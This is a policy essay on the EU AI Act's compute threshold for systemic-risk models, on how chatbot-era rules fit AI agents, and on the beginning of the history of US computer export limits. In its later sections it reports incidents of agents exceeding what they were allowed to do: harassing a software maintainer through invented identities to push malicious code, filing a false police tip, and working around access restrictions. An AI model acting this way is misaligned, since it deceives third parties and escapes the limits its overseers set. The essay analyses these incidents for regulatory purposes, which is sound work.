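Nobody has published a calculation that connects 10^25 with a particular danger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the number was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making and which cost tens of millions of euros to train. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, likewise think that legislators probably chose it to match the best models of the time. GPT-4's estimated training compute was just above it. Because the threshold began as a way to pick out the leading models of 2023, it was later hard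 to say what a correct update would be.

### From presumption to duties

The Act's extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act treats training compute as evidence of the first condition rather than as a separate condition, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

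The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission applies the presumption. A provider must estimate a model's total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and state the total to two significant figures. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total, since later training may push it over the threshold.

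A provider that thinks its model is harmless can say so in the notification. It bears the burden of proving, with actual or forecast test results, that the model will not match the most advanced models. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a capable model safe, because it regards such measures as something the law already requires.

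For models below the threshold, the Commission can use designation, a decision about one named model. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- test results, including how autonomously the model can act and which tools it can use;
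- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Two of the seven criteria concern how widely people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, gives bias as an example of a risk that becomes systemic when many people use the same model. Because how widely a model is used has little to do with its training, a compute threshold cannot detect this kind of risk.

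Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider with new reasons can ask the European Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again every six months after that. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some documentation duties do not apply to open models without systemic risk. Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, also requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

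The Commission interprets "serious incident" more broadly than California interprets its own term. It includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the company, even if nobody is injured. But the Hugging Face intrusion has exposed a possible gap. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release. One of OpenAI's models was unreleased, so the case, as in California, may depend on a condition other than the compute threshold.

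### Which operations count

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but most of the difficulty is in the exceptions.

| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
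|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
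| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Synthetic data can change the total a great deal. Suppose a company has a 400-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth to train a smaller model. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the company must count

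2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion = 8 × 10^24 operations,

including those spent on the nine-tenths it threw away. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the trillion tokens it kept takes only 4.2 × 10^23. The two together come to about 8.4 × 10^24, close to the threshold even before any other training.

If the company puts all 10 trillion tokens online, the compute used to generate them no longer counts toward the threshold, and the legal total falls twentyfold even though the model is the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This is a good reason to exclude data the developer collected from the web, but a poor one for data it generated itself.

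If a company buys examples written by a rival's model, the operations used to write them count on a plain reading, because the examples are private. Only the seller knows how many operations there were, so the buyer has to guess, and the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows in the reported total may not be enough to cover that guess. An error of the same size also matters near the threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and still have had no reason to notify anyone.

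The rules are clearer about models built from older ones. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pretraining run starts as work on the same model, so the compute total accumulates across versions. A company therefore could not report only the latest round of training, which is one possible reading of Anthropic's disclosure.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

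The Commission uses a lower threshold to help determine whether a model is general-purpose. Its indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a very versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can be general-purpose.

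The Commission based its 10^23 indicator on the compute typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters, a size that one of the Act's recitals treats as a sign of generality. In the Commission's eight examples, compute tracks parameter count only loosely. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took 7.5 × 10^22 operations and falls below the indicator, while the one with the fewest, 600 million, took 1.3 × 10^23 and is above it, because its developer used eleven times as much text.

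The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By July the Commission had raised it to 10^23, after deciding that several of its original examples were academic or non-profit research models and did not represent the models the Act should cover. Officials can evidently revise a number in guidance within three months, and that number may depend heavily on which models they pick as examples.

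Most companies that work with large models modify someone else's rather than train their own from scratch. The Commission regards such a company as a new provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Take a company that fine-tunes an open model with 400 billion parameters, originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original took

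6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it in the systemic-risk class. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. The company trains the model further on 100 billion tokens of legal and medical text, a large amount for fine-tuning, and uses 6 × 400 billion × 100 billion = 2.4 × 10^23 operations. That is 2 per cent of what the indicator requires, so the company does not become a provider. It would have to use more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original training text.

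The threshold changes if the company doesn't know the original model's total training compute and can't estimate it. For a systemic-risk model, the Commission then uses a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which the company would reach with 1.4 trillion tokens. With 2 trillion tokens, the company would be a provider with the full set of systemic-risk duties if the original developer had kept the total secret, but not if the developer had published it.

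The Commission says that few modifications now meet the one-third test and describes it as mainly forward-looking. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the fraction is too high. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 took about 5 per cent as much chip time as training V3 and roughly doubled the model's mathematics score. If a different company had done that work, the test would not have made it a provider. The test can also leave a large model with nobody responsible for its systemic risks. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the second company has added only 22 per cent of the original compute. The Commission could still disregard the test in both cases, because it is only an indicator and what matters in principle is whether the model changed significantly.

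### How a delegated act changes the threshold

The Commission can amend parts of some EU laws by delegated act, a measure that does not go through the ordinary legislative process. Article 51(3), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51*, provides that it "shall" do so for the compute threshold when this is necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". It can also add benchmarks and other indicators alongside compute. The procedure, mostly in Article 97, has five steps:

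1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states.
2. It publishes the draft for public comment, normally for four weeks.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit.
4. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Neither can rewrite it.
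5. If neither objects, the act is published and takes effect. They can shorten the wait by both declaring early that they will not object.

The comment period and the period for objections together take about four months, or seven with an extension. Drafting has no deadline, but if it takes three to six months, the whole process takes seven to thirteen months. In California, AB 1 would take about 27 months from the signing of the law it amends to make the same kind of change. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 1.9 and 3.3 in the seven to thirteen months a delegated act takes, which is tolerable for a tenfold adjustment.

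Choosing the new number is harder. Of the two kinds of progress that Article 51(3) mentions, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it takes ordinary models past a fixed number.

Legislators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years to cover the same capabilities. To keep pace with the largest training runs over the same period, at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, it would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^26, which is about 1,700 times the lower figure.

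The Act's definition favours the second reading, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, and the Commission has confirmed that it does not mean a fixed level of capability. But the definition concerns capabilities, and a threshold that rises with the largest training runs will cover the most capable models only if the companies with the largest runs also make those models. Anthropic's disclosure gives reason to doubt that they do.

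### Nearly two years of requests

In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August, when the rules for general-purpose models would begin to apply. The request was part of a paper on simplifying EU rules that also sought more support for European AI start-ups, according to Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. France's economy ministry was promoting such companies, including Mistral AI, the best-known French developer.

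By July Germany had joined in. Both governments wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Scientists also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who has often warned about AI's dangers. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September.

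The most detailed advice came from a study that Erben and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre as outside experts. One of them, Heim, had also co-written the 2024 defence of compute thresholds. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They argued that at 10^25 the Commission would have to deal with too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They wanted the Commission to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covered, how capable new models were and how fast algorithms were improving.

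Erben and colleagues acknowledged that more efficient algorithms were a reason to lower the threshold, and that the case for raising it rested partly on the regulator's limited capacity. They left it to policymakers to decide whether the threshold should flag the newest models or cover every model at a given level of capability. They also thought an error in setting the threshold would be tolerable because the Commission could designate any model wrongly left below it.

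In February 2026 journalists saw an internal list of the Commission's plans for the year. The priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). That article and *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) both report that the Commission had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models, though it was unclear whether it would still act on them that year. In April the Commission had still not committed itself to a new number for the threshold, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the old one within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

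Meanwhile the EU amended the Act by ordinary legislation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) describes its changes as targeted amendments to solve implementation problems. The Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses, in some cases until August 2028, but kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, the National Law Review notes. The Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of the package because it could change the number by itself. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus, still has 10^25 in Article 51.

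By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a delegated act on the threshold, published the list of systemic-risk models, or confirmed that it had designated any model.

Acting on the advice would have done some damage. With a threshold of 10^26, the presumption would no longer have applied to most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and the Commission would have had to notice and designate each one. Erben and colleagues could not have known this in 2025, when outsiders generally assumed that leading models would soon be far above 10^26. California is now considering lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, the opposite of what France and Germany wanted for Europe.

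### Does the design age better than a fixed number?

The EU AI Act has a remedy for each kind of error a compute threshold can cause, while California's only remedy is a new law. If the threshold catches a model it shouldn't, the provider can rebut the presumption. A company that trains a GPT-4-class model today with 2 × 10^25 operations can cite its test scores to ask for release from the extra duties, and it should have a strong case. This right makes a low threshold less burdensome and weakens the French and German argument for raising it. However, a small company still has to prepare the evidence and comply until it receives an answer.

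A drawback of the rebuttal is that a provider succeeds by showing that its model is behind the best, even if the model could still do serious harm. A model that could help an attacker break into a hospital's network in 2025 can do the same in 2027, when it is no longer among the most advanced, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

The Commission can designate models that the threshold misses, but only if it finds out about them. A model below 10^25 that matches the best ones has systemic risk under Article 51 even if it is never designated. But its provider has no duty to notify the Commission, which accepts that for now only the compute thresholds trigger one. R1 shows how designation can fail. It was well below the threshold when it matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics in January 2025, but the Commission could not designate models until that August. By then R1 was probably no longer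 advanced enough to qualify, because OpenAI had released o3, a stronger reasoning model, in April.

Erben and colleagues propose a way to catch false reports that could also find such models. The regulator would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Either the provider has understated the total or it has found a much better method, and the Commission would want to know in both cases. This requires people who can test models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 by the end of the year is right, that is about one person for every two models, without counting any below the threshold. In early 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*,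 an article on how distillation and reinforcement learning weaken the threshold, had already described the Commission as under-resourced.

The shortage of staff is the best argument for raising the threshold to 10^26, because each official would have fewer models to oversee. The argument is not decisive, because providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have to test them and report incidents, which they must now do even if no official ever examines the models.

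The power to amend the number has been the least useful part so far. By December 2026, nearly 23 months after France's request, the EU had not set a new threshold, although a delegated act should take about half that time. Over the same period, the EU proposed and passed the Omnibus in about eight months, with a vote in Parliament and the agreement of the member states. Governments and companies badly wanted to delay the high-risk rules before they took effect in August 2026. The threshold had no similar deadline, and Article 51(3) sets no date for a review. California's Department of Technology must at least report every year, although it cannot change anything itself.

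Lobbying is another reason the threshold may be set badly even though it is easy to change. A delegated act gets less public attention than a bill, and companies just above a threshold have a strong interest in raising it. France and Germany had domestic companies to protect and said what they wanted. People who might be harmed by a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations have no comparable lobby and may not know the model exists. Parliament can block an act that raises the threshold too far, but it cannot make the Commission propose one that lowers it.

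## Rules written for chatbots applied to agents

The European Commission can change the 10^25 training-compute threshold, but a new number won't fix a law that describes a kind of product that has since changed. Legislators wrote many of today's AI rules with chatbots in mind, which answer the person typing to them. Agents use websites, software and other agents to carry out tasks, and they often affect people who never chose to deal with them.

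Rules for chatbots usually assume that a person is talking with the system and can stop at any time. They also assume that harm comes through words, such as a lie, bad advice or encouragement to self-harm, and that one company provides the product and can state in advance what it is for. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says the EU's AI Act tacitly makes related assumptions, namely that a system's risks stay fairly stable over time and that each company involved has a clear role. The paper calls these assumptions "brittle" for agents.

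One example can test several laws. A traveller asks an agent for three nights in Porto for under €500. The agent is a consumer product that one company built on another company's model. It does four things:

1. It discusses the plan with the traveller and later reports what it has booked.
2. It emails a small hotel, and the owner replies and agrees a price.
3. It fills in a booking form on a railway's website.
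4. It hires a second company's agent to arrange a taxi, and that agent texts a driver.

Only the traveller chose to use an AI system. The likely harms are a wrong booking, a wasted room or money spent without permission. At least three companies each supplied part of the technology. The first company stated a purpose, booking travel, but could not have listed the steps.

### Article 50 and the duty to disclose

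Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI. It covers systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (European Commission, *Article 50*). On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved non-binding advice on how to read it, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. How Article 50(1) applies to agents depends almost entirely on these guidelines.

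The duty falls on the provider, the company that markets the AI travel agent. The traveller has no such duty, and neither would a firm that used the same product for business trips.

The disclosure duty covers AI systems "intended to interact" with people. The company intends its product to book travel, and writing to hotel owners is only a means to that end, so a strict reader could conclude that only the traveller must be told. The guidelines instead cover any agent *capable* of interacting with people while it carries out its task, and give bookings, correspondence, negotiation and purchases as examples. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with a person, it must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Lawyers at Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, point out that this goes beyond the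 literal text. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, already uses the word "capable" in its own advice. The EU's Court of Justice could still prefer the narrower reading, much as an American court kept to the words of an outdated definition in the MP3 player case.

An email that the agent sends by itself counts as direct interaction, and the guidelines suggest putting an AI label at the top. If the traveller properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself, the duty does not apply.

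The hotel owner counts as a natural person, even when acting for a business. The railway's form does not involve a natural person if only software reads it. If a clerk reads it later, it is less clear whether the agent is interacting with a person, because the guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange. The form may also have no field in which an agent could identify itself.

The duty excludes communication between machines, so it does not cover the first agent's request to the second, but it does cover the second agent's text to the driver. The guidelines also require an agent to disclose whom it acts for. The second company can comply only if the first company's agent passes on the traveller's name. A footnote suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store verified credentials for agents, which would help if both companies used them.

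The disclosure duty is mostly pointless for the traveller, who already knows she is using AI because she chose a product sold as an AI travel agent. Its provider can still hardly rely on the exception for obvious cases, because the guidelines limit it to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rule it out when a system's users include vulnerable people for whom the interaction is less obvious. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to their own users at every new interaction and at key steps, such as authorisation. Part of this is useful, since a traveller may want to know that a confirmation came from another AI system and not from a taxi company's employee.

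When an AI agent books hotel rooms by email, the labelling duty in Article 50(1) of the AI Act mainly helps the hotel owner, who learns that the correspondent is a machine and can insist on a deposit. The duty doesn't limit what the agent does. If the agent reserved rooms at 40 hotels and cancelled 39 of the bookings on the last day, it would still comply as long as it labelled all 40 emails. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine for leaving off the labels, which is the same as for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

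### High-risk systems and intended purpose

The AI Act's heavier duties on AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

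Travel booking is not on the Annex III list, so the high-risk rules do not apply to any of the four steps. They still would not apply if the agent also filled in a visa application for the traveller, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to examine visa applications, but not systems that applicants use to write them.

Suppose the traveller runs a small business and tells the same agent to read 60 job applications, pick five candidates and book their train tickets. Choosing job candidates is a listed high-risk use. If the provider's documents describe a travel product, the product was not high-risk when the provider sold it. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The traveller could therefore have to produce a risk-management system and technical documentation for software she can't inspect.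 It is harder to say who changed the purpose if she asked only for help with "the interviews" and the agent ranked the applicants without being told to.

The intended-purpose test worked better for products with one job. A company that sells software for sorting job applications cannot plausibly deny what the software is for. A general agent can do hundreds of jobs, and its provider can leave the high-risk uses listed in Annex III out of its documents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the annex's eight areas, and it cannot replace the intended-purpose test that way. The Omnibus has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

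Even when an agent is clearly high-risk, the qualities the Act requires may fit it badly. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The loss built up over many decisions, rather than from any single message, under pressure from customers who learned how to exploit the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency, two of the Act's measures of performance, suit such systems poorly, and that robustness is a better fit but hard to achieve.

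### The Future Society's analysis

Staes-Polet's *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* presents an analysis published in 2025 by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. It describes an agent as a general-purpose model with scaffolding, the software that lets the model use tools and take several steps. The Act therefore applies to both the model and the finished system. The analysis assigns safety measures to companies along the chain from model to finished system, and gives particular responsibility to the model's developer, which has the most expertise and money.

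This approach partly fills the gap left by the high-risk rules, because the duties for models with systemic risk apply whatever the finished agent is for. But whether a model has those duties depends mainly on the compute threshold. Two competing AI travel agents could do the same damage to a hotel's bookings, but if one runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and the other on a model trained with 5 × 10^24, the Act presumes systemic risk only for the first model.

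The industry code that explains these model duties mentions agents. According to Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, it lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that developers must evaluate. Gardhouse and Oueslati's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* objects that the code gives no guidance on harm that arises only when several agents interact and no single model's output is harmful. In the travel example, each agent might reasonably assume that the other had cancelled an unwanted taxi. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work at The Future Society, which had already mapped the Act onto agents in 2025.

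### California's companion-chatbot law

Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the bill was meant to protect people from emotional manipulation by chatbots, especially when a user talks of suicide. To apply it to the example, we can assume that the traveller and the hotel are in California.

The law's definition of a companion chatbot, which the law firm ZwillGen quotes in full, has three parts. The travel agent meets the first two because it has a natural-language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses. The third requires the system to be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A plain booking tool would not meet this requirement, but a general assistant that books hotels, remembers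 the traveller's divorce and asks how she is might well meet it.

The exemptions do not clearly apply to agents. They cover bots for customer service, business operations and technical support, and some stand-alone voice devices. A hotel's own booking bot would be exempt, but a guest's own assistant is not the hotel's customer service. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that, for products outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether it is a companion. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the definition might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants.

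If the travel agent is a companion chatbot, most of the duties make sense for its conversations with the traveller but have nothing to do with its bookings. Its operator needs a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users it knows to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. The operator's duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial might reach further. It applies if "a reasonable person interacting with" the chatbot would think it human. Read literally, that could include a hotel owner who gets its emails, although the legislature was plainly thinking of users.

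The EU's high-risk rules, which depend on a product's intended purpose, will miss more cases as products become more general and can do more that their providers never listed. SB 243, which depends on capability, will cover more products by mistake, because almost any good assistant will eventually be able to keep someone company. New York's companion law, also from 2025, is slightly narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or start a conversation unprompted. An AI travel agent may do both just to keep track of a seat preference and warn of a delay.

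The table applies the three rules to the four steps.

| What the agent does | Article 50(1), as the Commission reads it | High-risk rules | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with the traveller | Binds, mostly pointlessly | Silent | Silent, or binds pointlessly for a general assistant |
| Emails the hotel | Binds | Silent | Silent, unless courts read the disclosure duty literally |
| Fills in the railway's form | Silent if only software reads it | Silent | Silent |
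| Hires a second agent | Silent until that agent texts the driver | Silent | Silent |

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw agents harass strangers during an exercise in July 2026. AISI had asked the agents to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking, as was then its normal practice. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

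In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to other people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI warns against generalising from a few events in unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty instruction had made the task look impossible to complete as intended, but agents also behaved this way in runs with correct instructions.

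The UK is outside the EU, but the case shows what the EU's rules would cover. Inventing people is the opposite of the disclosure that Article 50(1) requires, so a working disclosure system would have removed part of the deception, but it would not have made the code harmless. No area in Annex III covers an attack on a software project, and neither does SB 243.

The case also does not fit the assumption that there is a single provider. Anthropic made the model, AISI built and ran the agent without the usual safeguards, and GitHub hosted the project under attack. The AI Act excludes testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. AISI's exercise took place on a simulated network with a live internet connection, so it fits neither description well. AISI's agents had not escaped, unlike those in the Hugging Face intrusion.

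### The false police tip

Anthropic was running its own tests on real websites the same month. It told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect, and asked the police to get in touch.

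The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them in early October, more than eleven weeks later. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's instructions to the model had the same weakness as a statute that lists what it forbids. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports the company's explanation that Claude was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The list covered the usual ways to do damage on a website but did not address false witness statements.

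Under the Commission's guidelines, a European version of this agent should probably have identified itself, since a detective was likely to read the tip and the message invited a reply. The tip would still have been false, but it would have been easier to dismiss. Oddly, the high-risk rules in Annex III don't cover systems that send the police unreliable evidence, though they do cover systems that help the police judge whether evidence is reliable.

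Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from its tests and internal work. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and that most came from persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The company has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

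None of these cases depended on a conversation with a user. A lower compute threshold might not have helped in Philadelphia, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. The danger came from letting a small model act on live websites without supervision, and the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show whether it will be used that way.

### Official responses since 2025

The Commission's July guidelines are the most concrete official response so far. They extended a duty written for chatbots to agents without a new law, and they were ready before the duty took effect. The Commission did better here than it has with its compute threshold. But guidance can only interpret the words already in the Act, and even a broad reading of "informed" does not give a hotel owner the right to turn agents away.

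Singapore's advice goes further in substance but is not binding. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in 2026, encourages organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data before it acts. Such a limit would have mattered in both of the summer's incidents, because AISI and Anthropic had each given their agents more access than was safe for the task. In October 2025, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, also called for continuous oversight of agents (ACM, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe*, 2025).

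In California, AB 1 deals with loss of control, while a separate bill to extend SB 243, the state's chatbot law, concerns minors and sexual content. The second bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would make the law's rules on conversation stricter but would not make its definition of the product fit agents any better.

### Does existing law already cover agents?

Some lawyers think the gap is much smaller. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that legislators defined an AI system by what it does so they would not have to update the definition for each new design. On this view, agents increase risks that the law already addresses in principle. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* adds that data-protection and cybersecurity laws also apply to agents.

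The critics accept that the Act's broad definition of an AI system covers most agents. The dispute is about which duties follow, because being an AI system brings few by itself. The AI travel agent easily meets the definition but falls outside most of the Act's obligations, since each has its own narrower condition.

General law is a stronger answer, since contract law already handles the hotel booking. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract even if no person has looked at the terms. Its drafters called such software an "electronic agent" and defined it by its ability to act without human review, a definition that also fits today's AI agents. If the traveller fails to turn up, the hotel can generally claim against her as if she had booked the room herself. If the agent spent €900 when she had allowed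 €500, she may have to pay the hotel and then try to recover the difference from the agent's provider.

Other branches of law cover less of the problem. The EU's revised product-liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under them, individuals can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a hotel company could not claim for a weekend's income lost to false bookings. Computer-misuse offences usually require a person who knew the access was unauthorised, and AISI neither told its agents to attack anyone nor expected them to. A charge of making a false report to the police would face the same difficulty, because nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. Two American law professors, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, have proposed judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour, since courts cannot look for intentions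 in a program.

Negligence law requires a loss worth suing over, even though it doesn't require intent. The false tip wasted a little police time. A thousand such tips from a thousand agents could make a tip line useless without giving anyone a claim large enough to bring. Rules that apply in advance are most useful for damage like this, which is small in each case and spread over many people.

Existing law also depends on the injured party being able to find out whom to sue. A hotel owner who has exchanged emails with an unidentified agent may not know who sent it. The Commission's guidelines would solve this by making agents name the person they act for, so that the owner could rely on ordinary contract law. But this part of the guidelines has the least support in the Act, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system and does not mention the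 person behind it.

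## US export limits on computers and chips, from the Cold War to Nvidia's H20

The European Commission can change its compute threshold but had not done so by December 2026. American officials have had a similar power over computer exports for decades and have used it many times. Their record shows how well frequent revision can keep a technical limit up to date.

US limits on computer exports date from the Cold War. In 1949 Western governments set up a committee in Paris, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. CoCom closed in 1994, but the United States kept its limits because fast computers help governments simulate nuclear explosions and design missiles. In 1996 it began sorting countries into four tiers. Most disputes concerned the third tier,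 which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

### A speed limit for computers

Officials rated computers by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas the AI laws count the total operations used in training. The formula, called composite theoretical performance, added up what a machine's processors could do at full rate and gave less weight to operations on shorter numbers. A 32-bit operation counted two-thirds as much as a 64-bit one. Manufacturers could calculate the rating from the design without running the machine.

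*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. In 2002 the limit for third-tier countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 974 times as high. The table gives the limits for civilian buyers in those countries. Military buyers faced lower limits until October 2000.

| Date | Licence limit (MTOPS) | Official reason | Level for advance notice, and its start |
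|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | First definition of a high-performance computer | None |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and wider uses | None |
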